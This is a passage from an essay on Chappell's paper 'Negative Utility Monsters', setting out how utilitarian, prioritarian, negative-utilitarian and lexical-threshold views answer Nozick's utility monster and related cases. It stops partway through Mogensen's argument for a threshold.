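# Richard Yetter Chappell's "Negative Utility Monsters" and the debate over giving suffering priority

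## Nozick's utility monster and the moral views in dispute

*Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) is a five-page paper by Richard Yetter Chappell in the journal *Utilitas*. Chappell defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should make lives go as well as possible in total, against an objection Robert Nozick raised in 1974. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else does that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everybody to it. Chappell responds by imagining a monster that starts out in immense suffering, and he finds it plausible that relieving this suffering should outweigh smaller benefits to everyone else. He concludes that Nozick's case is no longer a damning objection to utilitarianism. He thinks any force it retains comes from a more familiar idea, that a benefit matters more when the person who gets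 it is badly off.

The word "negative" in Chappell's title describes where his monster starts on the scale of wellbeing. Readers might instead take it as a reference to negative utilitarianism, the rival theory that we should minimise suffering, and expect a monster designed to embarrass its supporters, as Nozick's was designed to embarrass utilitarians. But Chappell never mentions negative utilitarianism, and the one rival theory he discusses at any length is prioritarianism, a close relative of utilitarianism. His arguments against putting suffering first are in other writings. His thought experiment still bears on views that give suffering priority, because it is about one creature's enormous suffering.

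Chappell is a consequentialist, which means he thinks that what we ought to do depends on how good the outcomes would be. According to *Our Purpose*, a web page about the textbook he wrote with Darius Meissner and William MacAskill, he teaches philosophy at the University of Miami and has written a book on Derek Parfit's ethics and a newsletter on consequentialism. The textbook, *An Introduction to Utilitarianism* (2024), includes replies to nine standard objections to the theory. "Negative Utility Monsters" belongs to the same line of work, on a small scale. Announcing it on his blog in *Num Nums* (2021), Chappell called it very short and simple, an old blog post expanded to about 2,500 words.

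### The monster and the sum

Wellbeing is how well or badly a life goes for the person who lives it. We can picture it as a line with a zero point. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, puts the zero for whole lives at the boundary between lives that are worth living and lives that are not. Shorter periods can also fall above or below zero. A week of torture is far below zero, even in a life that is well worth living overall. Without a zero point, we could still say that one life goes better than another, but not whether adding a person to the world raises or lowers total wellbeing.

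Classical utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with good and bad counted on one scale. A unit of wellbeing adds the same amount to the total whoever receives it, and whether it comes from removing pain or adding pleasure. Five units of misery in one life and five units of happiness in another therefore cancel out. Nozick objected to the indifference about who receives the wellbeing, while people who put suffering first usually object to letting happiness cancel out misery.

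In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick wrote that utilitarian theory "is embarrassed by the possibility of utility monsters" ("utility" is an older word for wellbeing). These are beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than the others lose. Suppose that one unit of some resource gives the monster 10 units of wellbeing and would give anyone else 1. If a hundred people hold one unit each and we give it all to the monster, they lose 100 units of wellbeing between them, the monster gains 1,000, and the total rises by 900. Giving everything to the monster raises the total however many people lose out, because each transfer yields a net gain of 9. So the theory seems to require that we all be sacrificed to the monster, which Nozick took to be unacceptable.

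Ordinary people benefit less from each further unit of a resource (a tenth meal does less for anyone than the first), and utilitarians use this fact to explain why their theory favours spreading resources around. The monster, however, benefits as much from its millionth meal as from its first. The example specifies how much the monster gains from each unit, but not how well or badly off it was to begin with. Most readers presumably picture a creature that is already doing fine and gets happier and happier, but the example doesn't require this, and Chappell's variant makes use of that fact.

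Parfit replies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot imagine the creature Nozick describes. In the full-scale case, several billion people live on starvation rations while everything else goes to the monster, and this distribution is supposed to produce the greatest sum of happiness. Because a small fraction of what the monster has would lift a great many people out of wretchedness, Parfit says its quality of life must be millions of times that of anyone we know. A simple calculation shows how such a figure could arise. If five billion people each lose only a thousandth of the wellbeing in a good life, the monster has to gain the equivalent of five million good lives just to make up the loss. Parfit then asks us to think of the luckiest person we know and to imagine a life a million times as much worth living. We cannot do this even dimly, and so he thinks the example loses much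 of its force.

Parfit argues that our horror at the monster is a poor guide to the case because we have not managed to imagine it. On his view, we probably picture a creature that gets only moderate pleasure from eating everyone, and utilitarians condemn that too. He does not deny that the utilitarian sum would favour a real utility monster if there were one. A defender of Nozick can answer that we can follow the stipulation without picturing a million-fold life, just as we can reason about a thousand-sided figure without picturing one. The strength of that answer depends on how far one trusts moral intuitions about bare stipulations, and philosophers differ a good deal on this.

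Parfit still thought utilitarians faced a problem. In the same passage he described another utility monster, an immense population whose members all have lives barely worth living, but whose total wellbeing exceeds that of a smaller population of people who flourish. The total is large because there are so many lives, so no single life has to be incredibly good. Parfit pointed out that this monster is neither impossible nor hard to imagine. His reply to Nozick therefore helps utilitarians only when a single individual is supposed to hold all the value.

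### Five departures from the simple sum

We can compare the views that compete with classical utilitarianism by applying them all to one choice. A machine makes a million people happy but puts one person in agony. While it is off, everyone's welfare is zero. Switching it on lowers one person to −1,000 and raises each of the million to +10. A classical utilitarian would switch it on, since ten million units of happiness far exceed a thousand units of suffering, and would do so for any number of beneficiaries above a hundred.

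Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They still add up wellbeing, but they first give each unit a weight that shrinks as the person's level rises. Suppose that, on some prioritarian's weighting, the units the one person loses count on average fifty times as much as the units the others gain. The loss is then equivalent to 50,000 units, still far less than the gain of ten million, so this prioritarian would turn the machine on. With only 2,000 beneficiaries, the gain would be 20,000 and the prioritarian would leave the machine off, whereas a classical utilitarian would turn it on. This prioritarian therefore requires more happiness than the utilitarian does to justify the agony, but a large enough amount would still justify it.

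The distinctive prioritarian claim is that the same improvement in someone's life has greater moral weight if that life is going worse, and this can hold between two people who are both well above zero. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, discusses a case of Thomas Nagel's in which a family can move to the city, where a child with a painful handicap would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the child's healthy sibling would flourish. Parfit gives the healthy child 20 and the other 10 in the city, against 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger sum, 34 to 30, so someone who chooses the city must think that one unit for the worse-off child outweighs five for the other. Parfit stipulates that these units are equal benefits, so that rising from 9 to 10 is as large an improvement as rising from 99 to 100. They are not equal amounts of money or treatment, which everyone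 agrees usually do more good for people who have less.

Another view gives extra weight to suffering as such. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, an essay against the whole group of views, calls this "weak" negative utilitarianism, on which happiness and suffering both count, suffering counts for more, and there is some rate of exchange between them. If suffering counts fifty times as much as happiness, a weak negative utilitarian switches the machine on, as the prioritarian did, but if it counts more than ten thousand times as much, the machine stays off. When nobody is suffering, a prioritarian still has a special reason to help a person at 9 before a person at 25, but a weak negative utilitarian does not. Ord also questions what "counts for more" could mean, since pleasure and pain have no natural common unit. The only coherent reading he can find is that we measure both by their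 contribution to a person's own wellbeing, then apply the extra weight when we ask how good the outcome is morally. The figures in the machine example follow that reading.

Strict negative utilitarians go much further. They hold that we should minimise suffering and that happiness has no value of its own, so they would leave the machine off even if it caused only a pinprick. But they also add up suffering across people. If the same machine lifted a million people from −10 to zero, it would remove ten million units of suffering while causing one thousand, and a strict negative utilitarian would start it at once. The view forbids causing suffering merely to increase happiness, but it requires concentrating suffering more heavily when that lowers the total. Ord distinguishes a similar view, "lexical" negative utilitarianism, on which happiness has value but no amount of it outweighs any suffering,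 so it serves only to break ties.

Negative utilitarianism is most often traced to Karl Popper's remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he denied that pain and pleasure are morally symmetrical and called for the least avoidable suffering for all. R. N. Smart named the view while attacking it. According to Ord, Popper replied that he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, never as a criterion of right action, so he was not a negative utilitarian himself.

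Many who feel the pull of Popper's remarks do not want to forgo a million people's happiness for the sake of a pinprick, and they may prefer a lexical threshold view. On this view suffering beyond some severity cannot be outweighed by any amount of good, although lesser suffering can. Mogensen gives an exact version for whole lives. Write T for a single life at some terrible, tortured level, X for any population we like, Y for any population made up entirely of lives above zero, and ≻ for "is morally better than". The claim is that there is some such level for which

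X ≻ X + Y + T

whatever X and Y may be. It is better to leave the world as it is than to add one tortured life, however many excellent lives come with it. Mogensen does not endorse the claim, and he notes that it only ranks outcomes, so that it does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. Ord's looser formulation, in terms of amounts of suffering, applies directly to the machine. If the one person's agony lies beyond the threshold, the machine stays off, and it would stay off for a billion beneficiaries or a trillion. If the agony falls short of the threshold, we are back to weighing.

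Minimalist views differ from all of these in their account of value itself. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, defines them as views on which one outcome is better than another solely because it contains less of what is bad. The bad thing may be suffering, frustrated preferences or unmet needs, and there are no independent goods to set against it. On Ajantaival's account, happiness can still be valuable in so far as it reduces or prevents something bad, for instance when a contented person is better able to help others. Considering the case in isolation, though, a minimalist would leave the machine off. They would add that the example misdescribes the million, because the scale stops at zero, a life with nothing wrong in it, and nobody can reach +10.

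A minimalist view resembles strict negative utilitarianism, and the two agree about the machine. But a minimalist view concerns only what is good and bad, so it can be combined with almost any account of how to act, including one that forbids killing or deception whatever the consequences. Strict negative utilitarianism is the minimalist view that suffering is the only bad thing, combined with the instruction to minimise total suffering.

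The wider family of views is called "suffering-focused ethics." Knutsson and Vinding, who defend such views, write in a general introduction that they give foremost priority to reducing suffering, and that a view can be suffering-focused to a greater or lesser degree. Some of these views are not theories about outcomes. Knutsson and Vinding give the example of a 1979 principle of Ohlsson's, which forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die or suffer unbearably as a result. As a categorical norm, it would rule out the machine without adding up benefits and harms. Most suffering-focused views are pluralistic, meaning that they hold that other things matter besides suffering, as the Center on Long-Term Risk also observes in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016).

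One can put suffering first and still accept that happiness has positive value, as weak negative utilitarians and lexical threshold theorists of the kind Ord describes do. Knutsson and Vinding find it plausible that nothing is good for its own sake, but they say their priorities do not depend on this, since they would still rank preventing severe suffering above creating any amount of happiness. An argument that happiness is good, if it succeeds, therefore refutes minimalists and strict negative utilitarians but is compatible with many other views that put suffering first. Some people who work mainly on suffering hold none of these views. Ord points out that a classical utilitarian may well think that relieving misery is, in many common cases, the most effective way to increase total well-being, a position he considers perfectly reasonable.

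## The argument of the paper, step by step

Chappell first published the argument as a short blog post in August 2018. He thought then that everyone should agree that the suffering monster ought to get the resources. In the 2021 paper he says only that this verdict strikes him as "very plausibly correct", and he adds most of the supporting steps.

1. If we set aside general complaints about demandingness and rights, what remains of Nozick's objection is the thought that one individual's interests should not outweigh everyone else's combined.
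2. A single life can plausibly contain only so much positive wellbeing, so a monster that starts at zero cannot gain enough to outweigh great harms to a great many people.
3. There is no such limit on how bad suffering can be in total.
4. A monster that starts in immense suffering, the "Negative Utility Monster" or NUM, could therefore gain more from a pile of resources than everyone else put together, and it seems right to give NUM the whole pile.
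5. So one individual's interests can rightly outweigh everyone else's combined.

The conclusion contradicts the thought in premise 1. That thought is general and applies however much the individual stands to gain, so one convincing counterexample is enough to refute it. The refutation doesn't depend on premise 2, so someone who believes that a life can be good without limit can still accept premises 3 and 4, and the conclusion with them. Chappell uses premise 2 to explain why he needs a new monster and why Nozick's case seemed so damning.

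Premise 1 considerably narrows the objection Chappell addresses. Some people object to any theory that demands great sacrifices of us, and others object to harming one person to benefit another. Chappell sets both objections aside because many other examples would illustrate them equally well. He thinks the utility monster is distinctive because it sets a single beneficiary against everyone else. Nozick seems to have cared more about the sacrifice, since he introduced the monster in a chapter on the moral limits on what a state may do to people. A reader who shares that concern can accept all five steps and still object to utilitarianism on that ground.

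### A limit on happiness but not on misery

Like Parfit, Chappell says he cannot conceive of a life so good that sacrificing everyone to it would maximise total wellbeing. We might try to make Nozick's monster conceivable by spreading its benefits over time, so that each sacrifice gives it another century of maximally good life. Then we wouldn't have to imagine a moment of bliss a million times better than any we know. Chappell doubts that this is enough, and he uses a hypothetical gamble to support his doubt.

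Suppose you can have either fifty more good years for certain, or a 50% chance of a hundred more good years and a 50% chance of instant death. Ageing would not spoil any of these years. Both options give you fifty years on average, so they would be equally good if every good year added the same amount to your lifetime wellbeing. Yet Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up the certain fifty. A hundred good years therefore seem to be worth less than twice as much as fifty. He suggests that this may be because much of our lifetime wellbeing depends on core projects, such as raising children or mastering a craft, that we can complete within a normal lifespan. Dying before we complete them would be a great loss, while further years after that would add relatively little.

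Refusing the gamble supports the idea that extra years have diminishing value, but it doesn't show that their total value has a limit. If the value of those years grew as the square root of their number, fifty years would be worth about 7.1 and a hundred would be worth 10. The certain fifty would then beat the gamble, by 7.1 to 5, yet a long enough life would still exceed any given value. A limit requires the value added by each extra year to shrink so fast that even an endless series of additions has a finite sum. Someone might also refuse the gamble simply because they dislike risk.

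For premise 3, Chappell relies on Parfit's claim that we cannot plausibly cap the badness of suffering. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) makes a similar point against people who think that each additional happy person adds less value than the one before. He argues that they cannot say the same about people whose lives are full of suffering, because "the badness of more such suffering would never decline." But Parfit's point there is about the number of people who suffer, and NUM is one individual. Chappell does not argue separately for the further step from a million wretched lives to a million wretched years in the same life.

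His explanation of the gamble does suggest an argument for it. Good years lose value once we have finished our projects, but suffering is not a project we can finish, and an hour of agony in the thousandth century presumably hurts as much as an hour in the first. But suppose we turn the gamble round, so that the choice is between fifty years of agony for certain and a 50% chance of a hundred years of agony, with instant death otherwise. If bad years simply add up, the two options are equally bad. Many people would probably take the gamble for the chance of escape, which suggests that to them the second fifty years add less badness than the first. Others would dread the full century too much to risk it. Intuitions are less clear here than in the happy version.

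A commenter on *Num Nums*, Chappell's post announcing the paper, proposed a harsher test modelled on the St Petersburg game, a famous gambling puzzle. You toss a coin until it lands tails, then suffer severe pain for 2^N seconds, where N is the number of heads. Half the time you suffer for one second, a quarter for two, an eighth for four, and so on. Each possibility adds half a second to the average, so the average is infinite. If the badness of pain in one life adds up without limit, it seems we should pay any sum to avoid playing. Few people would pay a million dollars to play the pleasant version. The commenter suspected that we might pay far more to avoid this one, but admitted that the case is less clear-cut than NUM. Chappell agreed that intuitions about good and bad probably differ in other cases too. But anyone who would refuse to pay an unlimited sum must either reject premise 3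 for single lives or disregard very small probabilities.

Given premise 3, Chappell can give the monster an enormous gain without an enormous level of wellbeing. A gain of a billion units can take a creature from zero to a billion, or from minus a billion to zero, and only the first requires an inconceivably good life. According to PhilArchive's *Citations of*, a list of works that cite the paper, Gregory Ponthiere has since proposed defining a utility monster as a being whose wellbeing is unusually sensitive to resources, whatever its total wellbeing. This definition fits Chappell's distinction between gains and levels, and NUM meets it as easily as Nozick's creature does. Neither of the two works on the list discusses Chappell's argument in detail.

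### Giving everything to NUM

NUM lives for as long as we care to imagine, suffers immensely at every moment, and cannot die. Chappell's original blog post did not include the last feature. A reader commented that all the cake in the world might raise the monster's welfare from minus one billion to minus one hundred, whereas killing it would bring its welfare to zero and leave the cake for everyone else. Chappell agreed that the example works only if the monster cannot be killed, and he added this condition in the paper.

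In the main case, we have to distribute eight billion resources that nobody yet owns. Chappell supposes that each could give either one human a week of relief from mild suffering or NUM a year of relief from torturous agony. We could therefore relieve every human for a week or NUM for eight billion years. Premise 3 matters here because if the badness of NUM's life levelled off after, say, the first million years, removing one later year of agony would hardly improve it, and the total might favour the humans. If the badness keeps adding up, the total favours NUM by an enormous margin, which Chappell does not find at all embarrassing for utilitarians.

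Kious (2025) gives a reason to doubt that suffering creates such strong claims on our help. *How Much Does Suffering Matter?* argues that when we are distressed about a loss, our distress adds little to the reasons other people already have to prevent the loss. If two patients are having identical heart attacks and only one is terrified, Kious thinks the doctor should toss a coin to decide whom to treat first. He cites Chappell when he warns against counting distress twice. If we counted every layer, someone distressed by a threat, and then distressed about being distressed, could become "a sort of utility monster". But Kious is discussing emotional reactions to loss, which he distinguishes from unpleasant sensations such as pain, and NUM's agony presumably consists mostly of such sensations. He also thinks it unfair for people to make themselves more vulnerable to distress than they need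 to be, and NUM has not done that.

Chappell then makes the case harder for utilitarians. He supposes that other people already own the resources, and that some of them will die if we take the resources away. He also stipulates that there will be no later generations, so that no one can appeal to our usefulness to them. Humanity can enjoy a last few years before it collapses, or it can end itself early to relieve NUM's remaining suffering. Utilitarians must favour the second option, and Chappell grants that this is "much less obviously correct" than the verdict on unowned resources. He claims only that it is defensible and shouldn't embarrass utilitarians.

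Chappell suggests that critics of the verdict may suffer from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things already are. We happen to hold the resources NUM needs, and he sees no reason why NUM should suffer for that. He writes that his own death would be a great loss to him, but much less bad than the centuries of agony NUM would otherwise endure. This is a good reply to people who favour the present owners only because they are the present owners. But Nozick held that people can be entitled to what they have because of how they came to have it, and many people also think it worse to take someone's life than to leave someone else without help. Chappell set these complaints about rights aside at the start, and he can leave them unanswered because his main argument does not depend on the harder case.

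### Why Nozick's case still seems damning

If it can be right to put one individual ahead of everyone else, we need to explain why Nozick's example convinced so many people. Chappell offers two explanations, and the more ambitious one resembles Parfit's reply. When we try to imagine Nozick's creature, we picture one whose happiness has a modest limit. Sacrificing everyone to that creature would lower total wellbeing, and we mistakenly assume that it is the creature Nozick stipulated. This explanation works even if wellbeing has no limit, as long as there is a limit to how much wellbeing we can imagine.

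Some readers will say they can imagine Nozick's monster and still find the sacrifice wrong. If they accept the verdict on NUM, they have to explain how the cases differ. Chappell thinks the difference is the monster's starting point, since Nozick's monster is at zero or above, whereas NUM is the worst-off individual in existence. Prioritarians care about this kind of difference, so the NUM example may simply be drawing on prioritarian intuitions.

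Some utilitarians respond to those intuitions by treating prioritarianism as a minor variant of their own view. Others treat our concern for the worse off as a useful rule of thumb, since resources usually do more good for people who have less, and there is usually more room to improve a bad life than a good one. Chappell notes that prioritarians may face a similar objection from Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", which is so badly off that even the slightest relief for it might justify great harms to everyone else.

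A journal referee suggested a case that neither explanation covers. NUM is at −220 and nine other individuals are at −200. We have ten resources, and each can relieve either two points of suffering for NUM or one point for anyone else.

| | NUM | Each of the nine others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −220 | −200 | −2,020 |
| All ten to NUM | −200 | −200 | −2,000 |
| One each | −218 | −199 | −2,009 |

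Giving everything to NUM produces the higher total and perfect equality, and it does most for the worst off. Utilitarians, prioritarians and people who value equal outcomes should therefore all prefer it. Some people may still want to hand out one each, because they think it better to spread benefits widely. Chappell replies that identical treatment is fair when everyone's interests are identical but seems unfair when one individual needs more and would benefit more. He admits he may be wrong, but he thinks the opposing intuition is too tentative to support a forceful objection.

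This case is easier for Chappell because the resources run out exactly when NUM has caught up with the others. If there were a hundred resources, a utilitarian would give them all to NUM, who would end at −20 while the other nine stayed at −200 each, for a total of −1,820. We could instead give NUM only the ten needed to catch up and share the other ninety equally among the nine, which would leave NUM at −200 and the others at −190 each. The total would be worse, at −1,910, but many people will prefer this outcome. Once NUM has caught up, the utilitarian can no longer use Chappell's appeal to greater need, and can appeal only to NUM's greater capacity to benefit.

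### A monster that harms nobody

The prioritarian explanation is also incomplete, because ordinary prioritarians may have to sacrifice others to Nozick's monster too. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its wellbeing, so that each further unit matters less. A billion people at 100 then count for 10 each, or ten billion in all. A monster with a wellbeing of more than 10^20 would outweigh them all, so these prioritarians would let the billion fall to zero if that were the only way to raise a monster from zero to such a level. The intuition that the sacrifice is wrong however much the monster gains therefore goes beyond ordinary prioritarianism.

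In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, published in *Synthese*, Stroppa looks for a theory that would respect a similar intuition. He does not discuss Chappell's paper, but his case bears on both of its explanations, harm and inequality. The Monstrous Conclusion is the claim that, for any population, there is a better population consisting of one individual. If it is true, a world containing only one sufficiently happy being would be better than a world of a hundred billion people with excellent lives, free from pain and domination. Nobody in the first world has lost anything to the one happy being, and there is no inequality in a population of one, so neither explanation can account for why the claim seems so hard to believe.

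Most leading theories about the value of populations imply that a lone Monster with enough wellbeing is better than the hundred billion. If each of the hundred billion has a wellbeing of 100, classical utilitarians have to prefer a Monster whose wellbeing is above ten trillion, and people who rank populations by average wellbeing have to prefer one whose wellbeing is 101.

Stroppa rejects the reply that we cannot imagine such a being. We cannot imagine the number of people in Parfit's own utility monster either, the population of lives barely worth living, yet philosophers still treat the claim that this population would be better (the "Repugnant Conclusion") as a serious problem. He argues that we can understand the thought that no number of such lives would be enough, and equally the thought that no amount of happiness for the Monster would be enough. If he is right, our verdict on Nozick's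 case need not be about a creature with a modest ceiling on its happiness, as Chappell's first explanation requires. But it is hard to tell by introspection whether we really grasp "however happy" or just generalise from moderately happy creatures.

Stroppa also doubts that anyone has shown individual wellbeing to have an upper limit. He recommends testing theories without assuming one, since a theory that works for unlimited wellbeing will also work for limited wellbeing. He finds it implausible that our theory of value should avoid the Monstrous Conclusion only because the laws of nature happen to rule out a being with unlimited wellbeing. This objection is stronger against Parfit, who called Nozick's monster a "deep impossibility", than against Chappell, whose limit comes from an account of what makes a long life good.

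Stroppa's own proposal is "asymptotic prioritarianism". On this view, more wellbeing always makes a life count for more, but how much it counts approaches a limit without reaching it. Utilitarians have to reject this limit because it restricts how much a life can matter morally, however good it is for the person living it. They can accept Chappell's limit without changing their theory, since it only restricts how good a life can be for that person.

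One formula with this shape values a life with wellbeing *w* at 1 − 2^(−*w*/100). A life at 100 counts for 0.5, a life at 200 counts for 0.75, and no life reaches 1. Two lives at 100 add up to 1, so together they outweigh any Monster.

But on the same formula, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds about 0.007 to the total, while a person at 800 is already within 0.004 of the limit. That one-unit benefit to the first person therefore matters more than any benefit to the second, however large. Stroppa finds this troubling, but he argues that prioritarians are already committed to something nearly as bad. He thinks they should agree that giving 100 units to someone at 10 is better than giving 101 to someone at 1,000, and that similar comparisons hold all the way up the scale. If each benefit is 1% larger than the one before and goes to someone sufficiently better off, then after 695 steps the benefit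 is over a thousand times the original and still matters less. So for any multiple, some people are so well off that giving them that multiple of the original benefit adds less to the total than giving the original to the first person. Asymptotic prioritarians add only that, for some people, this holds for every multiple at once.

Simply adding up these values across people creates a further problem. On the formula above, 145 lives with a wellbeing of 1 outweigh the happiest possible Monster, so the Repugnant Conclusion is even easier to reach than it is for classical utilitarians. Stroppa therefore suggests combining his view with others, such as a rule that only lives above some higher level of wellbeing make a population better, but he does not endorse any complete theory.

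Asymptotic prioritarians can nevertheless agree with Chappell about NUM, because their view sets an upper limit on how much a life can count but no lower limit. On the formula above, a life at −100 counts as −1 and a life at −1,000 as −1,023. They can refuse to sacrifice everyone to Nozick's monster, however much it would gain, and still give NUM the whole pile. Their view matches the two reactions Chappell describes better than ordinary prioritarianism does, but he cannot use it to defend utilitarianism.

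## What the case implies for views that put suffering first

Chappell uses NUM to defend classical utilitarianism, but people who put suffering first can accept his verdict on the unowned resources too. Classical utilitarians choose to help NUM because a year of its agony is a much greater harm than a human's week of mild suffering. Prioritarians have a further reason, since NUM is also the worst off. Someone who counts suffering fifty times as much as happiness still chooses NUM, because both harms are suffering and are multiplied equally. Strict negative utilitarians choose NUM because helping it leaves the least suffering. On a lexical threshold view, NUM's agony presumably lies beyond the threshold and the humans' mild suffering does not, so NUM would come first however many humans we could help instead.

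In Chappell's 2018 version of the case, each resource would make another person a little happier instead of relieving mild suffering. Views that discount happiness then favour NUM even more strongly, so the case cannot count against suffering-focused ethics.

The intuition behind the Negative Utility Monster (NUM) fits views that put suffering first. Chappell attributes our different reactions to NUM and Nozick's monster to prioritarian intuitions. But NUM is both the worst-off individual and the one in agony, so someone who thinks relief matters more than happiness will react to the two monsters in the same way as a prioritarian. To tell which idea explains our reactions, we need a case where the two give different answers. Suppose a creature that has lived a thousand splendid years is in agony tonight, and we can either relieve it or give an equally large benefit, in the form of pleasure,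 to someone whose whole life has been flat and joyless. Prioritarians who look at whole lives have to choose the joyless person, but I suspect many people would relieve the agony.

### Relief at the price of happiness

The views disagree when other people would lose only happiness. Chappell does not discuss the following variant of his case. NUM is at −10,000, and a million people are at 50, with no suffering in their lives. We can raise NUM by one unit, but each of the million would then lose one unit of happiness, without any pain or disappointment. If a pleasant evening adds about one unit to a life, each of the million loses one such evening. NUM is spared perhaps a few seconds of torture, which may well be as bad as a pleasant evening is good.

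Classical utilitarians refuse this trade because the loss is a million times the gain. But they would also refuse to relieve NUM completely if it meant the same loss. Complete relief is worth 10,000 units, a hundredth of what the million people would lose, so NUM would have to stay in agony so that a million people could have a pleasant evening. Some readers who readily gave NUM the unowned resources will find this hard to accept. A classical utilitarian can answer, much as Chappell answers Nozick, that we are imagining a monster worse off than the one in the case. Centuries of torture would put a creature far below −10,000, and relieving it might well outweigh the evenings.

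For people who give suffering extra weight, whether relief justifies the loss of a million units of happiness depends on how much weight they give suffering and how much of it is relieved. If suffering counts 200 times as much as happiness, relieving a single unit is worth only 200 units of happiness, which is too little. Relieving all of the suffering is worth two million, which is enough. Relieving a single unit would justify the loss only if suffering counted more than a million times as much as happiness.

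For prioritarians, the answer depends on how badly off NUM is. Suppose the weight of a unit of wellbeing doubles for every 1,000 units its recipient is worse off. If NUM is at −10,000, a unit for NUM counts about a thousand times as much as a unit for one of the others, so a prioritarian who uses this weighting would refuse to give up a million of the others' units to gain one for NUM. At −20,000, a unit for NUM counts slightly more than a million times as much, so the same prioritarian would accept the trade.

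Strict negative utilitarians accept the trade at either level, however much happiness is lost. They can reply that losing happiness nearly always causes boredom or frustration in real life, and that we intuitively keep counting these harms even though the example excludes them. This reply has some force, but strict negative utilitarians would accept the trade even if it spared NUM only a pinprick. Lexical threshold theorists accept any loss of happiness only to prevent agony beyond the threshold.

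Intuitions about a similar case vary. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers side with the people who leave because the city wrongs the child. He then changes the story so that the child lives in a far-off country and nobody benefits from her misery, although sparing her would still destroy the city's happiness. In this version, he is no longer sure that the happiness is too little to justify letting her suffer. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing a similar story by William James, says his intuition stays the same after this kind of change.

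### The Priority Monster

Chappell comes nearest to this variant in a footnote on the "Priority Monster". Pummer (2013) constructs this creature in his doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Distribution*, much as Chappell constructs NUM. He starts with Jane, the worst-off person alive, whose life is too miserable to be worth living. Someone who was just as miserable at every moment but lived much longer would be much worse off than Jane, and there is no limit to how long such a life could be. Pummer worries that prioritarians will have to spare this monster a mild headache rather than spare Jane many years of misery.

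Pummer argues that prioritarians cannot avoid this by giving the worse off only moderate priority. Suppose we can spare Alfred 365 days of intense pain, or spare Abby six minutes less than that. Abby's pain is no more intense than Alfred's, but her painful life is far longer. Anyone who gives real priority to the worse off should presumably help Abby. We can then compare Abby with someone far worse off than she is, whom we could spare six minutes less pain than Abby, and repeat the comparison with someone worse off again. After 87,500 such steps, the benefit is down to ten hours. If each choice is better than the one before, it is better to spare the last person ten hours of pain than to spare Alfred a year.

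A prioritarian could stop the series by limiting how much extra weight anyone can receive, however badly off they are. But then they must reject a step that looks as plausible as the judgments that made prioritarianism attractive. They could instead consider only how badly off people are at a given moment, since the monster is no worse off than Jane at any one time. Pummer replies that we could make the monster's pain more intense instead of making its life longer.

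The philosopher Philip Swenson described a related monster in a comment on *Num Nums*. It is more miserable than any of us, and giving it nearly all our resources would make it only slightly less miserable. Swenson uses it in his teaching to argue that we shouldn't give too much priority to the least well off.

Pummer's monster is a problem for prioritarians, but most suffering-focused views deal with it easily. Jane's years of misery contain far more suffering than a headache, so strict negative utilitarians help Jane. Lexical threshold theorists do the same if they apply the threshold to experiences, because a mild headache falls short of any plausible threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a view that applies the threshold to wellbeing instead, giving people below a certain level absolute priority over people above it.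 If Jane and the monster are both below that level, this view treats them as ordinary prioritarians do, and the monster's headache may take priority over Jane's misery.

The table shows whom each view would help. In the two middle columns, relieving NUM's suffering means giving up a million units of happiness. NUM is at −10,000 throughout, and Pummer's monster is as badly off as the example requires.

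| View | Unowned resources | One unit of relief | Complete relief | Monster's headache or Jane's misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | NUM | The million | The million | Jane |
| Prioritarianism, weight doubling every 1,000 units | NUM | The million | NUM | The monster |
| Suffering counts 200 times as much | NUM | The million | NUM | Jane |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | NUM | NUM | NUM | Jane |
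| Lexical threshold for experiences | NUM | NUM | NUM | Jane |

### What a limit on happiness implies

Chappell's claim that suffering in a life can add up without limit, while good cannot, concedes less to people who put suffering first than it may seem to. If we add up wellbeing across lives, then for any amount of suffering, some number of good lives is enough to outweigh it, which lexical threshold theorists deny. Suppose the best possible life is at +100 and NUM is at −10,000. No single good life can outweigh NUM's suffering, but a hundred of the best lives balance it exactly, and 101 outweigh it by 10,100 to 10,000. If NUM were at minus one billion, just over ten million of the best lives would outweigh its suffering.

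To get a lexical threshold this way, we would have to limit the total value of happiness across everyone. Simon Knutsson has suggested such a limit, in a passage that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2021) quotes in *Against Negative Utilitarianism*. If all happiness together could be worth at most a million units, it could never make up for two million units of suffering. Chappell's point about completed projects doesn't support this further limit, because having raised my children doesn't make it less valuable for you to raise yours.

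Within a single life, Chappell's claim has more radical consequences. If a person's good years can add at most 100 units in total, then agony worth −150 leaves that life below zero however much bliss follows. Chappell could try to avoid this by capping only the life's net value, at +100, so that enough bliss could offset any amount of agony. But if extra good years add little because the person's projects are complete, it is hard to see how they could offset much agony either.

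Some people will think that good and bad must either both have a limit or both lack one. Pummer is unsure whether they must match. If they must, he would give up the limit on good, because he finds it so hard to deny that another day in Hell always makes a life worse. Without that limit, Chappell would lose his explanation of why Nozick's monster is impossible.

### Arguments for and against a threshold

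Mogensen derives a lexical threshold without any appeal to limits on happiness. He starts from two claims that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to a world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living along with them makes the world worse.

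He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

Write T for one tortured life and L for one life that is only just not worth living. Suppose T were at least as good as some number k of L lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2k of them, and ten billion tortured lives at least as good as ten billion times k, which contradicts the first claim. So a single T is worse than any number of L lives. Now take any world X and add any population Y of good lives. By the second claim, there is some number n for which

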